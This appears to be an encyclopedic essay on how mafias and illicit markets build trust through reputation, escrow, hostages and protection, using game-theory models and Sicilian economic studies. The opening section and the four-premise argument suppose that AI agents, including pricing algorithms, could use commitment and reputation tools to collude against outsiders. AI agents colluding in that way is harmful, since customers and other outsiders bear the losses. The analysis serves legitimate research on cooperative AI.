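# Criminal organizations and illicit markets as evidence that trust infrastructure enables harmful cooperation

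## The trust problem among lawbreakers and the argument drawn from it

Criminal organizations and illicit markets depend on agreements that no court will enforce. A burglar sells to a dealer in stolen goods, a drug importer takes a shipment on credit, and two rival firms agree to keep prices high. Lawbreakers have had to find substitutes for the courts: hired enforcers, hostages, mutual surveillance and, since some of the trade moved online, customer ratings and services that hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive. Trust infrastructure is any shared arrangement, courts included, that makes promises between parties believable.

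Sociologists and economists study these substitutes partly because they show how much people can do without the state. A newer reason for interest comes from computer science, where some researchers want AI agents (AI systems that act on someone's behalf) to be able to make binding promises to each other and look up each other's past conduct. Lawbreakers built tools for both purposes long ago, and the people harmed were often outsiders, meaning people who are affected by an agreement but are not party to it and have no say in it. How much the designers of AI agents can learn from crime depends on what trust among criminals does to outsiders, and on why criminals find that trust so hard to establish.

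### Why a criminal bargain is hard to strike

Without courts, criminals lose more than the chance of compensation. Being open to a lawsuit helps an honest business borrow money or take payment before delivery, since the other side knows that the business will suffer if it breaks its promise. A drug dealer cannot offer that assurance even when he means to pay. Thomas Schelling, an economist known for his work on bargaining and conflict, described this disadvantage in a paper appended to the *Task Force Report* (1967) of the President's Commission on Law Enforcement and Administration of Justice. Lawful firms use legal and tax advice, credit, contract enforcement, premises, communications and advertising, and Schelling reasoned that the underworld must have its own suppliers of such services. The largest criminal firms might even serve as its government, setting rules, arbitrating disputes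 and enforcing discipline.

Lawbreakers also have trouble choosing partners. Anyone who joins a criminal deal has already shown a willingness to break rules for gain, and the people who would make the safest partners mostly stay away. Someone who breaks the law will not necessarily break his word, and many smugglers may pay their debts. But a newcomer cannot tell which smugglers will, and that uncertainty can be enough to stop trade. Gambetta's essay *Mafia* (2000, first published in 1988) borrows the economist George Akerlof's analysis of markets for bad used cars, in which exchange may collapse or never begin because buyers cannot judge quality and expect sellers to cheat them.

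Because criminals must work in secret, they lack most of the ordinary remedies for being cheated. They avoid written terms, which would be evidence. A swindled buyer cannot complain in public without admitting what he was trying to buy, so the swindler's next victim gets no warning. Every partner is also a possible witness. After half his family was murdered, the Sicilian mafioso Tommaso Buscetta decided in 1983 to confess everything he knew. Gambetta recounts that the confession brought nearly 500 people to trial in Palermo.

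Criminal careers also tend to be precarious. A dealer who may soon be in prison or dead has less to lose by cheating a trading partner than a wholesaler who expects to supply the same shop for twenty years. The effect is strongest when both sides know which deal will be their last, because neither then has future trade to lose by cheating. Since both can foresee this, they also have less reason to be honest in the deal before it, and so on back to the first.

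Honest traders also meet strangers, keep secrets and go out of business, and some criminals work with their brothers for decades. But criminals tend to face all these obstacles at once and without a court to fall back on. As a result, according to Gambetta, mafiosi think constantly about traps, spies and traitors, and an old boss advises a young member to be careful, "for the world is all infamous".

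### A game with an outsider in it

Game theorists model this predicament as the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual honesty to mutual cheating. Suppose a thief has stolen card numbers and a buyer has money. They trade at a distance and send at the same moment, so each must choose whether to send what he promised (cooperate) or send nothing (cheat). If both send, each ends up with something worth 3 to him. If neither sends, each keeps what he had, which is worth 1. If only one sends, the cheat has both the numbers and the money, worth 5, and his victim has 0. If the trade goes through, a cardholder who had no part in it loses 6.

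| What happens | Thief | Buyer | Outsider | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | −6 | 0 |
| Thief cheats, buyer cooperates | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Thief cooperates, buyer cheats | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both cheat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The thief gains more by cheating whatever the buyer does. He gets 5 instead of 3 if the buyer is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if the buyer cheats. The buyer reasons the same way, so both cheat and get 1 each when they could have had 3. The zeros in the outsider's column are a simplification. They fit a cartel (rival firms that agree on prices, output or market shares), because customers pay the full high price only while both firms keep to it, but they fit stolen card numbers less well, because a buyer who never paid the thief can still use the numbers.

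Now let the same two people trade again and again. Each follows a simple rule: cooperate until the other cheats, then cheat forever. How well this works depends on the discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of one unit of gain in the next round. It covers both impatience and the risk that there will be no next round, so a likely arrest lowers it. Cooperating forever brings 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

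3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

Two people who value the next deal at least half as much as the present one can therefore trust each other without an enforcer. They may still fail to, because if each expects the other always to cheat, always cheating is the best reply, however patient they are.

Criminals often change partners, and a cheat who moves on to strangers escapes this punishment unless the strangers hear about him. Suppose that news of a single act of cheating reaches his later partners with probability q. If it does, everyone cheats him from then on, and nobody holds that against them. If it does not, he carries on as before, at 3 a round. Cooperation now requires

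3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ[q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3]/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

When all cheating becomes known (q = 1), the threshold is 1/2, as before. It rises to 2/3 when half becomes known and to 4/5 when only a quarter does. If none becomes known, no amount of patience is enough. A reputation system, which records past conduct and shows it to future partners, works by raising q. Traders with a discount factor of 0.7 cheat each other if a quarter of cheating becomes known, but can cooperate if half does, with no change in their characters or in the law. The cardholder's loss then rises from nothing to 6 a round.

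*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for AI that helps people and machines cooperate, describes reputation as a valuable asset that can serve as collateral. The same condition can be read this way. A trader exposed as a cheat loses 2 in every later round of the game, so his reputation is worth 2qδ/(1 − δ) as collateral, where q is the share of cheating that comes to light and δ is the discount factor. He keeps his word when that is at least 2, the extra profit from cheating an honest partner once. For the traders with a discount factor of 0.7, the collateral is worth about 1.2 when a quarter of cheating comes to light and about 2.3 when half does.

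People who will not deal with each other again and have no reputation can put up collateral instead. Suppose each deposits a bond of size b and forfeits it by cheating. Against a partner who cooperates, cheating now brings 5 − b and cooperating brings 3, so cooperating is better if b exceeds 2. Against a partner who cheats, cheating brings 1 − b and cooperating brings 0, so cooperating is better if b exceeds 1. With any bond above 2, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, so it is the dominant choice even in a single round between strangers. With a bond between 1 and 2, each player does better to cooperate with a cheat and to cheat a cooperator.

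The bond is a commitment device, something that makes it impossible to break a promise or penalizes the person who breaks it. A hostage can serve the same purpose as money. The term here covers anything of value that a party loses by breaking its word, including compromising information as well as a person. Under third-party enforcement, the player deposits nothing in advance, and someone outside the deal punishes broken promises afterwards. Deterrence then depends on the penalty multiplied by the chance that it is imposed. An enforcer who catches one cheat in ten has to threaten a loss of more than 20, which may partly explain why violence appeals to people with unreliable information.

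In escrow, an intermediary holds the payment until both sides have performed. In the game, if both halves of the exchange must go through the intermediary, and he returns one when the other is missing, the payoffs of 5 and 0 are no longer possible and a cheat gets at most 1. Cooperating can then bring 3 and never brings less than cheating. Bonds and escrow both need someone to hold the valuables and judge who performed, and that person can cheat too.

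The thresholds in these conditions, 1/2, 1/(1 + q) and 2, depend only on the players' own payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, not on the outsider's loss. Every device would work equally well if the cardholder lost 600 instead of 6, or gained. When the players move from mutual cheating to mutual cooperation, they gain 4 between them and the cardholder loses 6. This is harmful cooperation, because it benefits the parties but harms outsiders by more than the parties gain. The honest trade is the worst of the four outcomes for the three people combined.

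Courts are a partial exception, because a judge can consider how an agreement affects outsiders. Judges refuse to enforce contracts to fix prices or sell stolen goods, so the parties need other ways to enforce them. Schelling observed that if garment makers agree on prices and hire thugs to punish those who undercut, they do so only because the government will not enforce the agreement for them. At the time, it did enforce some retail price agreements in some American states. Courts filter out harmful agreements only roughly, since customers pay more under either kind.

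### Where the argument comes from

The idea that the public might want wrongdoers to distrust each other is older than the online markets. In one sentence of his 1988 essay, the sociologist Diego Gambetta calls the mafia a case in which the public interest lies "in collapsing rather than building internal trust and cooperation". He credits the idea to a 1984 work by Schelling and does not defend it at length. Most of the essay concerns distrust among ordinary southern Italians, which he says mafiosi exploit and keep alive because they sell protection against it. He therefore treats trust inside the criminal group as harmful to the public, but not trust among the public, which would leave the group with less to sell.

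Schelling's own writing on crime from the 1960s points partly the other way. His paper for the President's Commission on Law Enforcement and Administration of Justice has a section on whether crime should be organized or disorganized, which includes an argument for organization. A lone hijacker may kill a truck driver to get rid of a witness, with no reason to care that the resulting outrage and extra policing also affect other criminals. A monopoly or trade association of criminals would care, and could impose discipline. *Crime and Economics*, excerpts from the same work that Harvard's student newspaper printed in January 1967, extends the point to illegal abortion. Schelling wrote that a large organization would have its goodwill to protect and "could not afford to mutilate so many women".

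Schelling called this argument important but not decisive, and he did not think it applied to every criminal trade. The excerpts also contain the opposing worry that large black markets may supply the profits and organization that let crime expand into other lines. Without those markets, crime might stay scattered and less able to corrupt officials. Schelling (1976), in *What Is the Business of Organized Crime?*, later defined organized crime as a monopoly maintained through extortion. If that definition is right, some of the discipline he had considered useful in the hijacking case also sustains the extortion.

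In the hijacking example, the outsider's payoff is positive. The truck driver is an outsider to any agreement among criminals, and he is better off if they can hold each other to a rule against killing. The payoff of minus 6 is therefore an assumption about a particular kind of deal, and how often it holds is an empirical question.

Dafoe and colleagues applied the idea to machines. In their agenda, they treat commitment and reputation as capabilities worth building, but they also devote a section to the harm that cooperation can do to people outside the cooperating group. Their first example is tools that help criminals work together, "such as cryptocurrencies, the darkweb, and associated reputation systems". They also list bidders who collude in an auction, students who share exam answers, peer reviewers who ask for payment, and pricing algorithms that might learn to collude without explicit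 communication. They claim only that the criminals' tools can be socially harmful, and they present no measurements of their own. They leave open when a gain in cooperative ability helps on balance, but hypothesize that large, widely shared gains usually do.

### Four premises to test

These remarks suggest an argument about AI agents that none of their authors wrote out in full. It has four premises, and evidence could overturn any of them:

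1. Criminals face a severe trust problem.
2. They solve it with devices that lawful people also use.
3. Those devices increase harm to outsiders.
4. Devices built for AI agents share the relevant properties.

If all four hold, there is good reason to expect that better commitment and reputation tools for AI agents will make some harmful agreements between those agents workable. This conclusion is fairly modest, since the argument would still be sound even if the tools did far more good than harm, as contract law presumably does.

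The case for a severe trust problem has so far rested mostly on reasoning about what criminals lack. It would be weaker if criminals seldom cheated each other even where no mechanism restrained them, or if most dealt only with relatives and old friends, who already give future dealings a lot of weight. Trials and informers' memoirs are full of betrayal, but they may exaggerate how common it is because betrayal often led to them. The evidence may also understate the problem, because ventures that nobody dared to start left no record.

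It is easy to accept, in general terms, that lawful people use the same devices as criminals. Gambetta takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams a list of four grounds on which people cooperate: fear of sanctions, economic interest, general values and personal bonds. He holds that the mafia relies on all four at once, and many family firms do too. The premise is less certain when it concerns particular devices. If the threat of murder holds criminal deals together, then criminals' ratings and escrow accounts have no real effect, and someone who builds ratings for lawful use has little to learn from them. A fair test looks for deals that hold where a device is present and fail where it is missing, with similar people and goods. Darknet markets, online marketplaces that sell mostly illegal goods and that users reach through anonymizing software, come close to offering such a test because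 researchers can compare sellers' ratings with their sales.

Most of the dispute is about harm. A device that helps criminals trade does not necessarily increase harm, because the trade might have happened anyway, or a worse one might have taken its place. Trust could multiply the number of deals and still reduce the number of shootings. It could also help a few criminals monopolize a market. Schelling noted that a monopolist who raises the price loses some customers, which might be a benefit if the product is a harmful drug. Supporting the premise requires comparing what happened to outsiders with what would have happened to them without the device, which is much harder than counting completed sales.

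The game suggests that a device supporting harmful cooperation between AI agents must penalize or expose cheating, and must work regardless of what happens to outsiders. A deposit that a program automatically takes from a cheating agent, or a shared record of agents' past dealings, could do both. But AI agents may be easier to monitor than criminals. Criminals design their arrangements to keep the authorities out, whereas a company that runs a marketplace for AI agents may be able to read every message and refuse any deal. The company would still need a reason to refuse when the agents on both sides are paying customers and the person who stands to lose is not.

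## Mafias as sellers of protection and contract enforcement

In nineteenth-century Sicily, even landowners and lemon growers with lawful businesses could seldom count on the courts, and many of them paid a mafioso instead. Diego Gambetta's theory of the mafia starts from such customers. He argues that mafiosi sell protection, including protection against cheats in ordinary trade. That makes the mafia a commercial form of third-party enforcement.

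### How distrust became a business

Gambetta takes much of his account from Leopoldo Franchetti, a Tuscan landowner who traveled through Sicily and published a study of it in 1876. Since at least the sixteenth century, Sicilians had been unable to rely on the law for fairness or protection. The island's Spanish rulers had encouraged distrust because they found it useful, and it then spread from public life into business. When nobody could predict whether cheats would be punished, agreements became risky, trade stagnated, and people avoided dealing with strangers. Ambitious men saw more profit in getting rid of a rival than in outdoing him, an attitude reflected in a Sicilian proverb that your enemy is the man in your own trade.

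In Gambetta's view, a mafia needed both an untrustworthy state and something to win. Villagers who distrusted each other and had no chance of advancement stayed poor and divided, but they had little reason to specialize in dominating their neighbors. Mafias instead appeared in Naples and Palermo, on great estates whose owners lived elsewhere, and in thriving districts of small farms.

A mafioso sold his reputation for violence. Many began their careers with violent acts and afterwards lived off the reputation these earned them. Franchetti wrote "Basta la fama" (the reputation is enough). Reputation also made protection cheaper to provide. *Land Reform, the Market for Protection and the Origins of the Sicilian Mafia* (Bandiera, 2002) quotes a former estate manager who had suffered constant cattle theft until he hired a mafioso as a guard. The guard seldom inspected the farm, but the thefts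 stopped because he had let it be known that he was watching over it. A guard who had already killed could visit rarely because thieves believed his threats.

However, violence alone is a poor basis for a business. Gambetta calls it risky and costly, and he treats it as partly replaceable, since a mafioso needs fewer threats where neighbors reliably keep silent or where the people involved are relatives. A mafioso also needs to give customers something for their money.

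### The coachman's horse

In 1863 a Neapolitan coachman complained that he had bought a terrible horse, which slipped on slopes and took fright at bells. Until recently a camorrista, a member of Naples's counterpart to the mafia, had controlled the horse market, checking the sales and taking a tip from both buyer and seller. The coachman called him "a great gentleman" and had been forced to buy without him because he was now in jail.

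Gambetta uses this complaint to work out what the two tips paid for. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a sound horse is worth 100 to a buyer and 70 to its owner, while a lame one is worth 20 to a buyer. If half the horses are lame and the buyer cannot tell which, he will offer no more than 60. Owners of sound horses then keep them, and only lame ones remain for sale. A guarantor whom everyone fears can make the sale of sound horses possible again. If he vouches for a sound horse and it sells for 85, buyer and seller each gain 15, and each can tip him out of that gain.

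If there were only one buyer, one seller and one guarantor, all three would be better off. But a real market has many sellers who all look equally untrustworthy, and the guarantor chooses which to recommend. So part of the seller's tip pays for a customer who might otherwise have gone to another seller.

A mafioso who guarantees horse sales could in principle vouch for every seller and collect from them all. Gambetta gives several reasons why mafiosi do not do this. Once a whole market has a reputation for honesty, a seller can benefit from it without paying. The mafioso would also have to watch every sale, since a single bad horse sold without his knowledge could ruin his reputation. He also needs buyers to credit him, rather than the seller's honesty, for a good purchase. Otherwise a buyer might return to that seller directly next time, and the mafioso would have nothing left to sell to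 either of them.

A year earlier, the same camorrista had helped the coachman pass off a blind horse as a good one. The buyer may have been a stranger whose single purchase was not worth protecting. Gambetta also suggests that the fraud was an advertisement, reminding everyone in the market what happened to people without a protector. On this view, a mafioso gains from keeping a limited amount of distrust in the market, because people who could trust each other without his help would not need him.

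Gambetta concludes that the mafioso sells trust as a positional good, one that a person can hold only if others lack it. His guarantee is valuable to one horse seller because a competitor does not have it. The competitor gains little by offering better horses or lower prices as long as buyers have no reason to believe him, so he has to find a protector or learn to use violence. Each choice makes sense for the person making it, but together they bring more murder, more cheating and worse goods. Many people who want no part of this emigrate, which leaves fewer to oppose it.

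One man's grievance is weak evidence for a theory of markets, and it does not prove that the camorrista meant the blind horse as a lesson. Gambetta cites later accounts that support the substance of the story, and he presents the advertising motive as an interpretation. The case is most useful for showing where the harm comes from. The same guarantee that protected the coachman from buying a bad horse also let him sell one, because his protector was protecting him, not the market as a whole. A public record of every seller's past sales would work differently, because one seller's good record need not make another's worse.

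### Protection that sends thieves next door

Bandiera found a similar problem in protection against theft, because thieves who meet a guard can rob someone else. She compares this to car alarms. If one of two identical cars has an alarm, thieves are more likely to take the other, but the first owner loses this advantage once both cars have alarms.

Her model has a fixed amount of land that yields a total income Y, divided equally among n landowners. Bandits take everything from an owner without protection. The mafia can save at most a share π* of total income. If k owners go without protection, the probability that each of the others loses his income is

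max{0, 1 − nπ*/(n − k)}.

Suppose ten owners have a total income of 100, and a mafia can save 80 percent of it. If all ten buy protection, each has a 20 percent chance of losing his income. If one goes without, he loses everything, and the risk to the other nine falls to about 11 percent. If two go without, the remaining eight are safe. Each owner therefore wants protection for himself and would prefer that his neighbors had none.

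In the model, owners tell the mafia what they would pay for each combination of protected and unprotected neighbors, and the mafia picks the combination that brings in the most money. To get protection, an owner has to match what his neighbors would jointly pay to keep him out. With two owners who earn 50 each, either would keep 50 rather than an expected 40 if the mafia abandoned the other, so each pays 10. With five owners who earn 20 each, any four would together gain 16 from excluding the fifth, so he must pay 16, which is exactly what protection saves him.

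In general, the mafia collects (n − 1)(1 − π*)Y as long as n is below 1/(1 − π*), and π*Y once n reaches that number. With the same figures as before, total income divides as follows:

| Number of landowners | Stolen | Paid to the mafia | Left to the landowners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 5 or more | 20 | 80 | 0 |

The amounts of land and theft are the same in every row. The landowners get poorer only because more of them are bidding against each other.

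Whether the landowners would be better off without the mafia depends on what bandits would take if nobody bought protection. In the simplest version of the model, bandits would take everything, so the landowners lose nothing by paying. Bandiera notes that the results are similar if the risk is smaller when all the land is equally unguarded. Suppose bandits would take only half in that case. Five owners who all refused to buy protection would keep 50 between them, whereas five who all bought it would keep nothing. But a single owner who refuses while his neighbors pay loses everything. The landowners are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and the mafia profits from their failure to cooperate with each other.

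In the model, the mafia also has a reason to leave some thieves alone. It earns most when it protects a share (n − 1)/n of all income, which is 80 percent with five owners and 90 percent with ten. If it stopped every theft, no owner would gain from a neighbor's exclusion, so the bidding would end and the mafia's income would fall to zero. Bandiera's argument does not depend on the coachman's account, but in both the protector benefits from continued danger. She adds that mafiosi might even commission some thefts.

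### Land reform and lemons

Sicily began to abolish feudalism in 1812, and the number of large landowners rose from about 2,000 to 20,000 by 1860. The whole countryside usually had fewer than 350 policemen, many of them former bandits. The barons' old private guards were now free to work for anyone. If Bandiera's model is right, mafiosi should have done best where reform had split the land among the most owners.

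To check this, she used an 1881 parliamentary survey of 70 towns in western Sicily. Prosecutors had described the local mafia, and she scored their answers from 0 (no activity) to 3 (very strong). She gave a 3 to one town whose prosecutor had written that "the mafia rules as a king". Mayors had reported whether most land lay in small, medium or large holdings. Mafia activity was at least moderate in 28 of the 55 towns with small or medium holdings, but in only 3 of the 15 with large ones.

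The average score was 0.71 points higher where land was divided. After Bandiera controlled for differences among provinces and for the share of land under vines, the gap was 0.59 points, which is only weakly distinguishable from zero. Towns with divided land were also 29 percentage points more likely to have any mafia activity. These are correlations in a small sample, and she says the data do not permit a rigorous test. Land division by itself accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the scores, and 22 of the 55 divided towns reported no mafia at all. The state may also have policed the divided towns worse, perhaps because large landowners were better at lobbying for police. That could produce the same pattern without any bidding among neighbors.

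Dimico, Isopi and Olsson (2017), in *Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*, went back to the original questionnaires and proposed the lemon trade as another cause. After the British navy adopted lemon juice against scurvy in the 1790s, foreign demand for Sicilian citrus grew enormously. One mayor reported a profit of 14,000 lire on a thousand lemon plants, compared with 50 lire on a thousand vines. A lemon grove needed walls and irrigation and took years to bear fruit, and a thief could pick several hundred ripe lemons in a night. Growers also sold through brokers they had little reason to trust, so mafiosi took part in the negotiations and enforced the contracts. A fruit on top of the gate meant that the owner had made a deal and that the grove was under mafia protection.

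The questionnaires asked local judges to name the most common form of crime in their districts. In 51 of 143 districts, the judge named the mafia. Judges were about 20 percentage points more likely to do so where citrus was a main crop, after Dimico and colleagues controlled for other crops, land policy and plantation size.

Some other factor might explain why lemons and the mafia appeared in the same places, so Dimico and colleagues also used frost, which kills lemon flowers within minutes. They predicted where citrus would grow from the length of the frost-free season and compared districts using only that prediction. The estimate rose to 54 percentage points. This method works only if frost affected the mafia solely through citrus, which is doubtful because mild coastal districts differ from cold mountain ones in many other ways. The climate records also date from 1961 to 1990. Using a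 police officer's map of the mafia from 1900, they again found more mafia on land suited to citrus. But the effect was small, with an increase of one standard deviation in suitability associated with an increase of about 1.3 percent in mafia intensity, so the direction of the link is better established than its size.

Dimico and colleagues' larger sample gives Bandiera's explanation mixed support. The mafia was more common where mayors said that the reforms had succeeded in dividing the land, but the degree of division made no significant difference. Large plantations also raised the likelihood of a mafia. Dimico and colleagues suggest that the reforms mattered because they made the barons' armed guards available for hire. If so, the supply of violent men explains more than landowners' bidding for protection. Either way, property owners were buying protection that the state failed to provide.

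### What the wider population lost

Mafia protection can be worth the fee to each customer and still make the region poorer. This effect is hard to measure in Sicily, because the mafia has been there since the beginning of the Italian state, so there is no period without it to compare against. In *The Economic Costs of Organized Crime*, Pinotti (2012) therefore studied Apulia and Basilicata, two southern regions that organized crime reached in force only in the 1970s. Members of the Sicilian mafia and the Camorra moved there partly to escape assassination and partly to open new smuggling markets, reasons that had little to do with the local economy.

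Pinotti compared Apulia and Basilicata with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of Italian regions with little mafia activity, choosing the weights so that the average matched the two regions before organized crime arrived. Over the next thirty years, their output per person fell 16 percent behind the control. The gap in murders went from zero to three a year per 100,000 people, which is twice the Italian average. Electricity consumption fell even further behind than output, so the gap in output did not merely reflect a shift to unreported business. Private investment had shrunk, and less productive public investment had partly replaced it.

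Becker and Klößner (2017), in *Estimating the economic costs of organized crime by synthetic control methods*, reran the estimate on the same data with different software and found only minor differences. Their check does not address the design's main weakness, that any other misfortune particular to these two regions in the mid-1970s would count as a cost of the mafia. Pinotti repeated the estimate for regions without much organized crime and found no comparable drop, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

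Fenizia and Saggio (2023), in *Organized Crime and Economic Growth*, studied what happens when the state pushes a mafia out. Since 1991 the Italian government has been able to dismiss a mayor and council it suspects of mafia ties and send in outside commissioners, usually for about two years. They matched the towns in 211 of the 245 dismissals up to 2016 with similar towns in other regions. Before the dismissals, employment in the two groups had moved in parallel. Nine years afterwards, the dismissed towns had 16.9 percent more private-sector employment and 9.4 percent more firms than expected from the comparison towns. Industrial property prices were 15 percent higher. Average wages were 4.6 percent lower, mainly because many of the new workers took low-paid jobs.

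Several details point to the mafia as the reason. Dismissals unrelated to the mafia had much smaller effects. New firms appeared mostly in industries where mafias have traditionally been strong, such as construction and waste disposal. Towns that re-elected politicians from the dismissed councils saw no significant growth. However, a town's council is not the same as its mafia, and the government chose which towns to act on. When Fenizia and Saggio compared towns within the same region, they could match only 163 dismissals, and the gains were smaller and less certain.

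Firms that had won public contracts before a dismissal tended to lose workers afterwards, while the rest of the local economy grew. This bears directly on the idea of trust as a positional good, because it is what one would expect if the old arrangement had favored a few businesses at the expense of their competitors. However, a past public contract is only a rough sign of mafia connections. Neither study separates the effects of the mafia's guarantees from those of its threats, bribes and murders, and a gang that robbed people without ever vouching for anyone might do just as much damage. The estimates show that mafias harm the economies of the regions they dominate, but not how much of that harm comes from making promises believable.

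### Is it really protection?

Many of the people who paid would have found the word "protection" absurd. In 1872 a Dr. Galati, who owned a lemon grove outside Palermo, wrote that a "man of honor" was using violence to force him to sell it. In a 2012 version of the citrus study, Dimico and colleagues gave an example in which thieves take nearly 70 percent of a grower's profits and the mafia and the grower get about 15 percent each. The percentages are based on assumed values rather than records, but the example shows how a grower can be better off paying and still regard the offer as extortion.

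Gambetta accepts much of this. He quotes Franchetti's remark that the line between a harm avoided and a benefit gained is partly artificial. When violent men dominate most of local life, whatever averts their hostility may also win their friendship. A shopkeeper who pays a man not to break his windows may find that the same man scares off bandits, disciplines suppliers and gets rid of a competitor. The coachman was cheated as soon as his protector went to jail, which suggests that at least some customers received a real service.

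A related objection is that mafias create the demand for their own protection. According to a parliamentary report of 1876, Sicilian landowners ended up hiring the most violent bandits as guards, which turned daring crime into a career. *From Wild West to the Godfather*, a theoretical paper on the market for enforcement, models a mafia that always gains by preying on unprotected property, because each theft raises demand for its services. In the model, real enforcement and extortion therefore support each other, and the poor, who cannot pay for protection, suffer the thefts that it diverts from the rich.

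Gambetta again concedes the main point, since in his own explanation of the blind horse the mafioso spreads distrust. He replies that, wherever the distrust came from, the buyer still needs a good horse, and it is not irrational for him to pay for help. This defends the customer well, but it gives less support to the description of the mafia as a business that makes up for a lack of trust, because the mafia also has an interest in keeping distrust alive.

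Other critics find the commercial picture too narrow. Scalia (2016), in *Crime, Networks and Power*, argues that by defining the mafia as an industry of private protection, Gambetta neglects its politics and its place in Sicilian society and culture. Marco Santoro's book *Mafia Politics* (2022) makes a similar argument. According to a review of the book, Santoro holds that the protection mafiosi offer is deeply personal and that they aim to protect everyone in their area. If they succeeded, their protection would not be a positional good. The buyer of the blind horse is one counterexample to the idea that they do protect everyone.

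Besides selling protection, mafiosi smuggle, lend money, deliver votes and keep order. On the smuggling and other trade, Gambetta's essay argues that scholars have confused a change in the mafia's line of work with a change in what makes it a mafia. A mafioso may move from cattle to construction, but in both he uses violence to keep competitors out. As for government, the essay likens the mafia to "a confederation of local governments not always at peace". Conversely, in a passage that appears in *Organised Crime, State, and the Legitimate Monopoly of Violence*, the historical sociologist Charles Tilly called war making and state making protection rackets with the advantage of legitimacy. If mafias are primitive governments, they differ from better ones in whom they protect and who can hold them to account.

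### Where impartial enforcement is missing

The theory gives a reason to doubt that weakening trust is a good way to fight crime. If mafiosi profit from a shortage of honest enforcement, then courts that serve everyone would take business from them. A service that makes promises believable would then protect the public, provided that it is open to people whom no mafioso would bother to protect.

Evidence from other countries is consistent with this. Bandiera describes work by Curtis Milhaupt and Mark West, who found that over twenty-five years, membership in the yakuza, Japan's criminal syndicates, was lower when people filed more civil lawsuits. This could also be because strong gangs discourage people from suing. Bandiera also cites a survey by Timothy Frye and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya of 203 small shopkeepers in three Russian cities, who saw protection rackets as a substitute for ineffective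 police. As in Sicily, Russia's transition to capitalism had spread private property faster than the means of defending it, and former KGB officers and unemployed soldiers were available to provide protection.

A lack of enforcement cannot be the whole explanation, because all of Sicily had a weak state, yet in most districts the judges did not name the mafia as the main form of crime. Valuable property and men with experience of violence also seem to have mattered. Adding police is not enough either. Fenizia and Saggio cite research by Christopher Blattman and colleagues in which more policing led to more gang rule. The council dismissals seem to have worked better because they changed who ran the town, and Fenizia and Saggio attribute part of the growth to greater trust in local institutions.

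Gambetta points out that Italy's Fascist government partly suppressed the mafia because it did not need the mafia's votes. Democratic governments have needed those votes and have sometimes made deals with the men who could deliver them. An authoritarian state that crushes local monopolies of force is itself a monopoly, which Gambetta likens to a bigger and better mafia.

Even excellent courts would take away only some of the mafioso's customers, because people with illegal agreements would still need him. Bandiera notes that in 1876 mafiosi were already enforcing a cartel among millers near Palermo, as well as guarding estates.

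## Hostages, kinship and group responsibility inside criminal organizations

Mafiosi enforce other people's bargains, but they also have to rely on each other, often with nobody above them to enforce their own agreements. One solution is for each man to give the others something he would hate to lose. Thomas Schelling illustrated this in 1960 with a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling's solution, quoted in Gambetta and Przepiorka's *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy* (2019), is for the prisoner to confess to an act that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, to commit such an act in front of the kidnapper, "to create the bond that will ensure his silence".

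### What makes a good hostage

In *Credible Commitments*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1983) applied the idea of hostages to ordinary business. He distinguished commitments, which partners exchange to protect a relationship, from threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage over a rival. He thought that efforts to support exchange generally promote efficiency, while preemptive moves are commonly antisocial. Crime fits this division badly, because a hostage held to guarantee a cocaine shipment supports an exchange, but much of the harm falls on people outside it.

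A smuggler who takes a shipment on credit can leave a hostage with his supplier. The hostage has to be worth more to the smuggler than the money he could make by disappearing, and should be worth little to the supplier. If the smuggler leaves a valuable car and then pays in full, the supplier may claim that the payment was short and keep the car. He has much less to gain from keeping the smuggler's brother, whom he would have to feed and guard. In the standard illustration, a king who loves his two daughters equally sends as a hostage the one his rival is less likely to want to keep.

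Suppose a hostage is worth h to the giver and αh to the holder, with α between 0 and 1. In the trade in stolen card numbers, it binds the giver if h is more than 2, just as a bond does. If the holder would lose future business worth F by keeping the hostage unfairly, he has no reason to keep it as long as αh is no more than F. Cash has an α of 1, so strangers who will never meet again (F = 0) cannot safely use it, because any deposit big enough to bind the giver is also worth stealing. Marketplace operators who hold vendors' deposits face the same temptation. If α is 0, the holder gains nothing by keeping the hostage, so it can be worth as much to the giver as the deal requires.

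A holder may be tempted to keep even a hostage he has no use for, because the giver would pay to get it back. The supplier could keep demanding ransom after the smuggler had settled his debt. The supplier might also not carry out his threat, since killing the smuggler's brother recovers no money and may start a feud. A smuggler who expects him to back down has little to fear from cheating.

When both sides hold hostages, each can retaliate if the other demands a ransom. Gambetta and Przepiorka quote the 1992 testimony of Giacomo Lauro, a state witness, about the cocaine trade. He said that Colombian suppliers sent family members to Europe, where their lives guaranteed the suppliers' promises, and that the suppliers' partners in the Calabrian mafia sent hostages to Colombia.

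Most criminals can hold someone hostage without locking them up. In RCMP's *A matter of mistrust*, the sociologist Paolo Campana explains that mafiosi usually know where a man's relatives live. Killers murdered eight of Tommaso Buscetta's relatives, including two sons and a brother, and more after his confession. The earlier murders may have weakened the mafia's hold on him, because it could no longer threaten the relatives it had killed. None of the eight had any role in the mafia, so this bond harmed people who had made no promise.

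### Secrets as collateral

Compromising information has many of the qualities of a good hostage. Knowledge of a partner's old crime may be worth little to the person who holds it, but exposure could send the partner to prison for years. Gambetta and Przepiorka add that a secret is easier to hide than a captive, and that the person who made the promise bears the risk himself. If he breaks the promise and is exposed, the police punish him without knowing about the bargain they are enforcing, even if the partners will never meet again. Gambetta's *Codes of the Underworld* (2009) covers such bonds in corrupt networks and among pedophiles online.

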